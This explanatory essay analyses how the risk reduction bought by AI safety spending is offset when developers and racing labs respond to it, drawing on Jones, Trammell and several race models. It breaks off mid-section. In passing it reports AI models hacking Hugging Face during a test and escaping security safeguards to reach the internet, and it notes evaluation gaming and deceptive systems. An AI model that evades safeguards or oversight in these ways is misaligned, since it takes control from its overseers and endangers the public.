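# Valuing AI safety interventions when the risk itself reacts to them

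## How is AI safety spending valued, and what does the usual calculation assume?

Philanthropists, companies and governments fund AI safety work to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The money pays for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, evaluations (tests of what a system can and will do), policy work and public warnings. To measure how much good this spending does, people mostly borrow the method that health economists use to compare vaccines with bed nets. They estimate how much harm a programme prevents and divide by its cost.

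The method works better for asteroids, whose paths don't change in response to what astronomers publish, than for AI. The risk from AI depends on the choices of developers, governments, funders and voters, who can all learn about safety work and change what they do because of it. Reflexivity means that a risk changes because people respond to estimates of it or to efforts to reduce it. A fixed-behaviour estimate of an intervention's effect assumes that nobody else changes what they do. The net effect is the change in risk after everyone has responded. The published figures for AI safety are, with small exceptions, fixed-behaviour estimates.

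### The price of a basis point

The standard calculation has three inputs:

value per dollar = (fall in the probability of catastrophe × what is at stake) ÷ cost

Analysts often measure reductions in the probability of catastrophe in basis points because the reductions are small. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a programme that lowers the risk from 5% to 4.99% reduces it by one basis point.

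One example comes from Impact List, a website that ranks wealthy philanthropists by the expected good of their donations. *Introducing Impact List*, the forum post that launched the site, measures such work in "cost per microprobability", the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million. For AI safety the site uses about $1.2 million. Reducing the risk by one basis point, or a hundred microprobabilities, therefore costs $120 million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that reduction saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $150 each. The top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes, save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so on these figures AI safety is at least twenty times cheaper per life saved.

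Counting future people can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. *Thresholds 1 What does good look like for longtermism* puts the number of morally valuable beings the universe could hold between 8 × 10⁹ and 5 × 10⁵⁵, which makes a basis point of risk equivalent to between 800,000 and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives. This uncertainty matters less when a funder is choosing between two AI safety projects, because the stake multiplies the value of both. If a project raises the risk, a larger stake makes it worse.

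The fall in probability is the input that is hard to estimate, and it has little support. Impact List's developer relies mostly on language models to synthesise existing research, with some manual review, and calls the results very uncertain. The site does not separate the average effect of past spending from the effect of the next dollar, or try to measure whether one donor's gift displaces another's.

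An older figure comes from a discussion among effective altruists, who try to direct charity by evidence and calculation. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?* (2021) favored funding robustly estimated work at $100 million per basis point and leaned weakly against it at $1 billion. It worked backwards from a single unnamed project that people in the field had recently become willing to fund. In 2022 its author called the numbers "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and worried that others would build on them. Impact List's $120 million falls inside the range, but this is weak confirmation because the language models behind it drew heavily on existing effective-altruist research.

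The 2021 range measures willingness to pay, while Impact List's number is an attempt to state a price. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) argues that people have confused the two and overvalued projects as a result. It cites a figure of $20 billion per basis point from the funder Open Philanthropy, which it interprets as the highest price at which such work would still beat global health. Funders should not pay that much if cheaper basis points are available.

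His own estimate, some years old when he posted it, works from the top down. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it has between 300 and 10,000 members, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that careers so far have averaged three to seven years. Combining these guesses gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, a nearly 700-fold range. The median is about $27 million, but the mean is about $94 billion because in a few simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. A funder who cares about expected results should instead average basis points per million dollars. With the same guesses, that average is 0.136, or about $7 million per basis point.

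Bottom-up estimates do not help much. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, values the career of one additional researcher. The result depends on how far the risk falls each time cumulative research effort doubles. Hazem uses 5%, based on a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10%. He says that nobody has measured this figure, and that the field as a whole might be lowering the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points depending on the value assumed. He also started from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group wrote that its published figure was 25%. Hazem added a correction and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

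The large funders may hold better numbers in private, but a commenter on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* points out that they have little reason to publish them, because they receive their money whether or not they do, and publishing invites criticism.

### Jones's planner

Academic economists have instead asked how much a society would be justified in spending. The most explicit answer is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high.

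His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, the figure regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. American agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives, that amount would justify spending 5–10% of income each year if the money removed the whole risk. The calculation does not count benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes.

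Jones turns the argument into a choice by a planner, a single representative person who stands for the whole society. The planner divides income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. The danger strikes once, at the end of a period of T years, and the planner maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility of consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction given safety spending x, β discounts the future, and V is the utility of the rest of life if humanity survives. Spending x is optimal when one more dollar on safety adds as much expected future utility as it subtracts from the utility of present consumption.

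The effectiveness of spending enters through δ(x). Without any spending the risk is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1% in his baseline. Only a fraction φ of it can be removed at any price (one half in the baseline). A further parameter, ξ, is the fraction of this removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate, also one half. If the planner spends a share s of GDP in each of T years, the remaining risk comes to

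(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

With T at ten years, the best share is 15.8% of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Greater effectiveness (a higher ξ) does not always mean a bigger budget. Lowering ξ to 0.2 cuts the best share to 7.2% because the spending reduces risk less, but raising ξ to 0.8 also cuts it, to 12.5%, because less money is enough to achieve most of the possible reduction.

Jones cites no measurement for φ or ξ, but his baseline can be converted into the forum's units, dollars per basis point of risk removed. According to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones, 1% of American GDP is a little over $310 billion, so a full year's GDP is about $31 trillion. In the baseline, spending that sum removes half of half a percentage point of risk, or 25 basis points, at about $1.2 trillion each. Impact List's price is lower by a factor of ten thousand. Diminishing returns can explain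 only a small part of the difference, even though Jones considers trillions and the forum millions, because in his formula the first dollar already buys risk reduction at roughly $0.9 trillion per basis point. The rest seems to come from different assumptions about how much risk a given amount of money can remove.

Because the parameters are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing δ₀ from between 0% and 2%, φ from between 0 and 1, and ξ from between 0 and 0.99, and varying the value of life and the length of the period. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Jones shows that the best spending is zero when the product of ξ, T and the value of the lives threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of GDP, is below one, because even the first dollar then costs more than it is worth. In the baseline the product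 is 3 (0.5 × 10 × 0.6). If the removable fraction were five times smaller, the product would fall to 0.6, so a low risk combined with an ineffective technology is enough to make the best spending zero.

However, the March 2025 version appears to contain a large units error. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, so a planner should not accept the trade. The cause seems to be that Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, while the planner's objective counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years divides the baseline score by ten, to 0.3, and the best spending in the baseline becomes zero. A higher risk would reverse this again. At 5%, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites,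 the score is 1.5. The error doesn't undermine his framework or the argument that even selfish people should pay a lot to avoid a substantial chance of death, but the 8% average deserves much less confidence than the coverage of it suggests.

Even with the units corrected, Jones's model assumes that the planner has no rivals. The probability of extinction depends on x but not on anyone else's decisions, so no developer in the model releases a system sooner, and no government becomes less cautious, because the safety budget has grown. φ and ξ are never negative in any of the ten million runs, so spending never raises the risk, and a safety programme can at worst waste its money.

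Jones knows that the world differs from his model. He closes the paper by noting the huge effects that AI companies have on everybody else, and he described the race between them to Gilson as a classic prisoner's dilemma, which his equations leave out. Each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its competitors anyway.

### Adding everyone else's response

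To put the missing actors back, separate what an intervention does by itself from what it leads other people to do:

total effect on risk = direct effect + the sum, over all actors, of (change in the actor's behaviour × effect of that behaviour on risk)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation pays for a tool that catches dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and that the tool would lower the probability of catastrophe by one basis point if everyone carried on as before. A developer now feels safe enough to release its next model two months earlier. Each month of earlier release adds 0.2 basis points of risk, so this response adds 0.4. A government sees that the tool works and requires one more company to use it, which lowers the risk by 0.1. Overall, the probability of catastrophe falls by 0.7 basis points.

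The offset share expresses the same result as a single number. It is the fraction of the fixed-behaviour effect that responses take back, in this case 0.3, and the net effect equals the fixed-behaviour effect multiplied by one minus the offset share. For a project that costs $120 million and would buy one basis point if nobody responded, the consequences look like this:

| Offset share | Net change in risk | What the $120 million buys |
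|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls by 1 basis point | risk reduction at $120 million per basis point |
| 0.3 | falls by 0.7 basis points | risk reduction at about $171 million per basis point |
| 1 | none | nothing |
| 1.5 | rises by 0.5 basis points | added risk, at $240 million per basis point |

The share can also be negative, when responses enlarge the effect. At −0.5 the same project lowers the risk by 1.5 basis points.

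An offset share of 0.3 raises the price by 43%, which is small beside the other uncertainties, since NunoSempere's range for the price spans a factor of nearly 700. But the price grows without limit as the share approaches 1, and above 1 the intervention does harm, however little it costs. A funder therefore needs to know how likely the share is to be near or above 1 much more than its precise value, and a full estimate has to assign probabilities to a range of offset shares.

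Most of the dispute about AI safety work concerns three cases. In one, developers may adapt to evaluations. Once regulators or customers watch a test score, a company can raise it without improving what the test is meant to measure, which is known as gaming. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay from September 2026, similarly warns about people chasing legible safety metrics and companies hiding problems instead of fixing them, in ways that produce deceptive AI systems.

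Safety research may speed up progress in capabilities, because a system that reliably does what its users want is also a better product. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that teaching a system what people value may itself require substantial advances in capability.

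Publicity about AI risk may alter the race to build AI, because warning people that AI could overpower humanity also tells them that AI will be powerful. NunoSempere fears that this attention draws in developers who put private gain ahead of the shared danger. He leaves this possibility out of his price range, which counts only the good that the safety community has done.

The offset share is also harder to define for publicity. A warning has an effect only if people act on it, so the estimator must first decide which responses are the intended effect (such as a new law) and which are offsets. Where that choice is arbitrary, it is better to add up the responses and report only the net effect.

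Crowding out happens when funders spend less on safety because someone else has paid for the work. In *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, this happens because companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it benefits them no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a foundation pays for work that a company was about to fund, the company can spend its own money elsewhere, and its systems end up about as safe as they would have been without the gift.

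Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Here the company keeps its safety team and the donated work makes each system safer, but the company responds by building something more powerful or releasing it sooner. Someone who checked only the safety budgets would not notice this response.

Crowding out also has a built-in limit that risk compensation lacks. A company can withdraw only the safety work it would otherwise have done, so when donated work replaces the company's own like for like, the offset share cannot exceed 1. The economist Philip Trammell has used a formal model to study whether risk compensation could leave the world in more danger than before.

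## Can making AI safer lead a developer to take more risk?

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell 2024) models a single AI developer with no competitors, so its result doesn't depend on a race. People outside the company do some amount of safety work, S. The developer observes S and then chooses C, which represents its AI's capability, how widely it deploys the AI, or both. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe at once or proves safe and benefits the developer. The developer does no safety work of its own that outside work could crowd out, so risk compensation is the only possible response.

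The order of these moves matters. If the developer chose C first and outsiders added safety work afterwards, the full effect of that work would be to lower the risk. A fixed-behaviour estimate assumes this order. In practice, developers respond to safety work, but with a delay.

### The developer's choice

The model needs two formulas, one for the probability of survival and one for what survival is worth to the developer:

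P = e^(−C/S)

payoff if everyone survives = C + k

Trammell sets capability, C, to zero at the most capable AI system that carries no risk of catastrophe, rather than at no AI at all. Survival is therefore certain when C is zero, and it becomes less likely as capability grows and more likely as safety work grows. The constant k is the value the developer places on life when C is zero, on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero. One unit of C is the increase in capability that adds one unit to the developer's payoff.

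The developer wants the highest expected payoff, P × (C + k). A small increase in C raises the payoff by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by the proportion 1/S. It is worth adding capability until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The developer therefore chooses

C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

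P = e^(k/S − 1)

If k is positive, meaning that the developer prefers life without advanced AI to being wiped out, this probability falls as S rises.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 0.61. Suppose outsiders then double the safety work to S = 4. If the developer stayed at C = 1, survival would rise to 0.78, which is the figure we would get by assuming fixed behaviour. But the developer moves to C = 3, and survival falls to 0.47. The offset share is about 1.8.

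The extra risk makes sense for the developer, whose expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because a 47% chance of a future worth four units is worth more than a 61% chance of one worth two. The move is a loss only for people who value survival more than the developer does, for instance because they care more about future generations. On the same scale, someone who set k above about six would prefer the original situation.

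Whether more safety work improves the chance of survival depends on the sign of k. If safety work doubles, the developer wants to double C + k. If k is zero, the developer doubles C, so the ratio of capability to safety stays the same and the chance of survival remains 1/e, or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, the developer more than doubles C (in the example, C triples), and the chance of survival falls. It rises only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer considers life without advanced AI worse than extinction.

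For a small addition of safety work, the formulas give an offset share of 1 + k/C. This is above 1 whenever k is positive, and largest when the developer has just begun to take risks. Few executives would accept a 53% chance of killing everyone, and the numbers aren't forecasts. But they show that even a rational developer with no competitors can take enough extra risk to offset all of the safety gain or more.

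### A limit on what capability is worth

The model so far lets the developer gain without limit by adding capability. Trammell calls this unrealistic, since more capable systems also cost more to build and run, and at some point a developer would stop even if safety were no concern. Suppose that point is C = 3. With k still at 1, the developer reaches it when S = 4, and further safety work can't induce any more capability:

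| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

As safety work increases, the probability of survival first falls and then rises. Starting from S = 2, doubling the total amount of safety work makes catastrophe more likely, tripling it leaves the probability unchanged, and only a larger increase makes catastrophe less likely.

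Trammell uses aircraft as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore caused accidents by making flying common. Once people were flying routinely, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response. Doing so would make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers the few minutes of the safety video.

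The comparison is inexact because it uses total crashes on the falling side of the U and crashes per flight on the rising side. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, the relevant measure is the total. The sharp corner at S = 4 is also artificial. Trammell expects that even near the limit, users of a safer system would take a little more risk, but far too little to cancel the gain.

### Safety work as a price cut

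Trammell uses an analogy about vegetables to explain why the developer reacts so strongly. A government that wants people to eat more carrots funds better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots. They may also buy more potatoes if they like both in a stew, or fewer if either vegetable will do.

The developer in effect trades off capability against survival. Under the formula e^(−C/S), doubling the safety work lets it have twice the capability at the same probability of survival. Safety work therefore reduces how much survival the developer must give up for extra capability, just as the farming research lowers the price of carrots. If k is zero, survival is worthless without capability, and the developer uses the whole benefit of the safety work to increase capability, so its probability of survival doesn't change. If k is positive, survival has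 some value by itself and the two goods are easier to substitute for each other. The developer then increases capability so much that its probability of survival falls.

Safety work can also make caution more attractive. If it helps modest systems more than powerful ones, a developer gives up less capability for the same gain in the chance of survival. This can't hold at every level of capability, because survival is already certain at C = 0. Safety work adds nothing there, so its benefit must grow with capability over at least some range.

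Trammell gives S/(C + S) as another survival formula, under which safety work only reduces the risk that capability adds, and writes that all his results hold for it as well. Survival still dips, but at a different level of safety work. With k = 1 and the limit at C = 3, the developer jumps to the limit as soon as S passes 1, so survival drops from 1 to about 0.25 and then climbs. The step from S = 2 to S = 4, which lowered survival by 13 percentage points under the first formula, now raises it by 17 (from 0.40 to 0.57). Even the direction of the effect therefore depends on the exact shape of the survival curve, which nobody has measured for AI.

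### When the developer misjudges the risk

Many people who work on AI safety think that large developers underestimate the danger. Underestimating it makes the world riskier but doesn't necessarily change the effect of additional safety work. Suppose the developer always believes that twice as much safety work exists as really does. With k = 1 and no limit on capability, it chooses C = 3 when S is 2, and survival is 0.22. Doubling S lowers survival further, to 0.17, so safety work still backfires.

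More depends on whether the developer misjudges how much the new work helps. If it thinks doubling S allows four times the capability at the same risk, when the true figure is two, it compensates much more. In one version of this error, the developer acts as if safety work were S² instead of S, and the same doubling lowers survival from 0.22 to 0.02. A developer that underrates new safety work compensates less.

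Misjudgements of this kind have already happened. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It had therefore been too optimistic about its safeguards during those months.

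### Are developers holding anything back?

In the comments under Trammell's post, one reader objected that developers will only offset safety work by taking more risk if they are already showing "meaningful restraint". Worries about safety must be holding them back a lot from what they could achieve. The commenter didn't think developers were holding back, and thought they might never do so, in which case they would go as fast as they could until they succeeded or everybody died. A developer that is already at its limit can't respond to safety work by taking more risk, so the benefit of that work isn't offset.

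Trammell largely agreed about the situation at the time. He wrote that he didn't know whether risk compensation was important for AI, and that he generally expected it to be only partial, since measured safety efforts usually seem to do some good. But he thought there was a good chance that developers would become more restrained. Once a system could bring something like utopia if it worked and disaster if it didn't, a developer might stop far short of the limit of what it could build, and more safety work would then move it closer to that limit.

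In 2026 developers began to restrict or delay their models. Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April but didn't make it generally available. In the document that accompanied the model, it explained that this was because of the large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its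 next model until at least January.

We can learn more about compensation from how these companies ended or limited their restraint than from the restraint itself. Anthropic had made wider access to Mythos-level models depend on better safeguards. Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic judged these safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and wrote that its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could.

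In Trammell's terms, S went up and C rose almost immediately afterwards, because C includes how widely a developer deploys its AI. This doesn't prove that the risk rose. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards whatever the request) in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. But before June only selected partners could use a model of this class, and afterwards anyone could try to get past its safeguards. An estimate of the classifiers' value that held Anthropic's behaviour fixed would have compared Fable 5 with an unprotected public release, which Anthropic had already ruled out.

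The November delay has the same structure. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it lasts at least six weeks, and that Amodei said he could extend it if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Faster safety progress therefore means an earlier start. If a developer applied such a rule strictly and went ahead whenever its estimate of the risk fell to a fixed level, safety work would bring each model forward without making it any less dangerous when it arrived. The offset share, measured per model, would then be 1. Real rules are less mechanical, and safety research can also uncover problems that prolong a delay.

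It is harder to tell how far below their limits the developers are. Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a frontier model and using it for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. By that standard, the companies are still close to full speed. Lifland also quotes Amodei as calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

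On the other hand, developers may be holding back more than their schedules suggest. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it (Mills, 2026). If the companies are withholding finished models because of the danger, better safeguards could lead them to release those models very quickly.

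The commenter's objection is therefore weaker now than when it was made, and Trammell's conjecture has partly come true. The offset share is probably well above zero for work that makes withheld models safe enough to release. Nobody can tell from these events whether it exceeds 1, because that depends on what the companies would have released without the safeguards and how dangerous those releases would have been.

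### Which safety work is least offset?

If safety work mostly leads developers to deploy more capable systems, the obvious remedy is to look for work that doesn't. Trammell would like to greatly reduce the risk from medium-capability systems that developers were going to deploy anyway, without doing the same for powerful systems they are afraid to release. That favors better monitoring of models already in public use over a method that would reassure a company about its most dangerous unreleased model. The drawback is that developers already put more work into systems they are about to release, so outside help with those is more likely to crowd out their own.

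Safety work is also worth more when a developer takes longer to respond with more capability, because the risk is lower in the meantime. The release of Fable 5 suggests that this delay can be very short when a company has a finished model waiting for safeguards.

Trammell also favours work that developers underrate. In the extreme case, outsiders would improve safety in secret, but this is rarely possible because a developer has to know about a method to use it. Another commenter suggested a more practical version, which is to correct exaggerated claims about what a safety project has achieved. The same reasoning supports research that shows developers how dangerous their systems are. The commenter who raised the problem of restraint argued that much technical safety work already does this. It gives developers a shared understanding of the risk, which makes the most optimistic one less likely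 to press ahead alone.

The most direct option is to combine safety work with a limit on capability. In the worked example, a rule that held C at 1 while safety work doubled would preserve the whole gain, raising survival from 0.61 to 0.78. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. A limit that rises with S allows some of the compensation that a fixed limit would prevent. How much it allows depends on how far capability may rise for each improvement in safety, and on whether the people who set the limit overestimate the improvement.

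## What happens to a safety gain when developers are racing?

The developer in Trammell's model had no competitors. A developer with rivals has another reason to take risks, because whoever gets ahead may win most of the market. Holding back also protects it less, since a rival can still cause the catastrophe. Researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013, and they disagree about how much of a safety gain remains.

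### Precautions as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

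Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely, by the same small amount, if the team wins, which happens one time in n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so s × e/µ = 1/n, or

s = µ/(en)

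with complete precautions if this comes to more than 1. When µ and e are both 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and face 80%. Teams that know their own or each other's capabilities run a higher risk still.

The model doesn't include safety research, but it is easy to add. Suppose a discovery halves the time that precautions take, so that the score becomes c − s/2. A team now gains half as much by cutting corners, and the equilibrium level of precautions doubles. With two teams the risk disappears, and with five it falls from 80% to 60%. A fixed-behaviour estimate would put the value of this discovery at zero, because teams that kept their old precautions would be as dangerous as before.

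A discovery that protects even careless teams has a different effect. Suppose it gives a team with no precautions at all a probability a of success, so that the winner's AI works with probability a + (1 − a)s. Each precaution now adds less, and teams take fewer of them. For two teams with µ and e at 1, the same reasoning gives:

| Protection without precautions (a) | Precautions chosen (s) | Disaster if precautions stayed at 0.5 | Disaster after teams respond |
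|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.33 | 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10% | 20% |

A little protection makes disaster more likely, and at a = 0.2 the offset share is 2. Once the teams have dropped every precaution, more protection lowers the risk because they have nothing left to cut. The chance of survival therefore falls and then rises as protection increases, as it did in Trammell's model with a limit on capability.

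### A discovery that everybody adopts

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this problem in 2022, called the safety-performance model. The research group Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn it into a web app. The group introduces it by asking readers to explain a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet the systems that companies deploy several years later are as risky as before.

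The model starts from a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. The discovery raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer system. But a company can also move along the new curve to a system that is more capable and about as risky as its old one. If its rivals do this and it doesn't, it will probably lose to them. Competition can use up the entire gain, in which case the offset share is 1.

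Modeling Cooperation treat an offset share above 1 as an edge case and think it highly unlikely in practice. It requires both a discovery that helps at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race. The table above also depends on a special formula, in which each precaution adds the same amount of safety and reduces speed by the same amount, so it is weak evidence that real safety work backfires.

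The safety gain remains when companies are at the model's "performance boundary", where further performance is prohibitively expensive, just as it did at Trammell's limit on capability. As alignment gets cheaper, total safety may therefore stay flat for a while and rise only after the companies reach that boundary.

Safety research therefore does the most good among companies that care least about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. But if a safety discovery also makes it easier to build more capable systems, it raises that limit, and these companies will take some of the gain as performance, though probably less than they would have if they had been further from the limit.

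### How much do racing labs take back?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

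Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard (the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet) at every later stage. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger from the models it already has.

Each lab wants the highest value of

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe. H adds up the hazard over the whole period, and each lab's research contributes a third of it. T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. Every surviving lab is worth B, and the one that wins commercial leadership also gets a prize Π. The lab's chance of winning the prize is

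p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

Only differences in finishing dates affect p. If every lab finished a year sooner, each would still have a 33% chance. With κ at 0.075, finishing a year before both rivals raises a lab's chance from 33% to 55%.

Whether a lab will accept another month of delay depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which H would fall if all the labs took a month longer. When one lab delays alone, H falls by V/3. The lab also loses r through discounting and some of its chance at the prize. That second loss comes to κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value (one half). Setting the benefit against the losses and multiplying by N, the lab accepts the delay only if

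V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. The rest is three times the discount rate, because each lab counts the danger to itself and ignores the danger to the other two. A common rule that slowed all three together would be worth accepting whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%, because no lab would fall behind the others and the benefit to every lab would count. In the main scenario, the racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, they finish in 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

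Gan then varies the safety yield, the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research adds:

| Safety yield | Risk if labs kept their speed | Research share labs choose | Risk after they respond | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.34 |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 0.29 |

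Across these cases, the labs offset 26–34% of the gain by racing faster. With a higher yield, each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but there is less danger to remove. At the racing speed the second effect is slightly stronger, so waiting becomes a little less worthwhile. Extra safety effort has a similar result. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, research would rise to the remaining 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the same limit on the White House accord of September 2026, which requires audits of companies' safety controls but doesn't restrict their speed.

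In this model, the labs' response can also increase the benefit of a safety gain. If the yield is a quarter below the baseline, delay adds so little safety that the labs race at the 95% maximum, with a risk of 89%. Raising the yield back to the baseline lowers the risk to 75%, because the labs slow down. If they had stayed at 95%, it would have fallen only to 81%. The slowdown nearly doubles the benefit, and the offset share is about −0.8. Equal improvements in safety research can therefore have offset shares of opposite sign, depending on how good the research was to begin with.

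Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offered them as judgments. Gan bases the safety yield on the same example, setting it so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to the 40% that the group expected under strict regulation. He assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value and that half of the hazard comes from having powerful models in use rather than from training new ones. He also assumes that the labs race at 50%, and he chooses κ so that they would want to. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a lead for labs to race that hard, but it is not evidence that they do race.

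If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The 26–34% range comes from the 75% scenario and doesn't account for crowding out, because the labs' own safety effort is fixed.

### When faster safety research favours restraint

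Two other economists, Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety progress in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, both firms face a hazard λ that would end their profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

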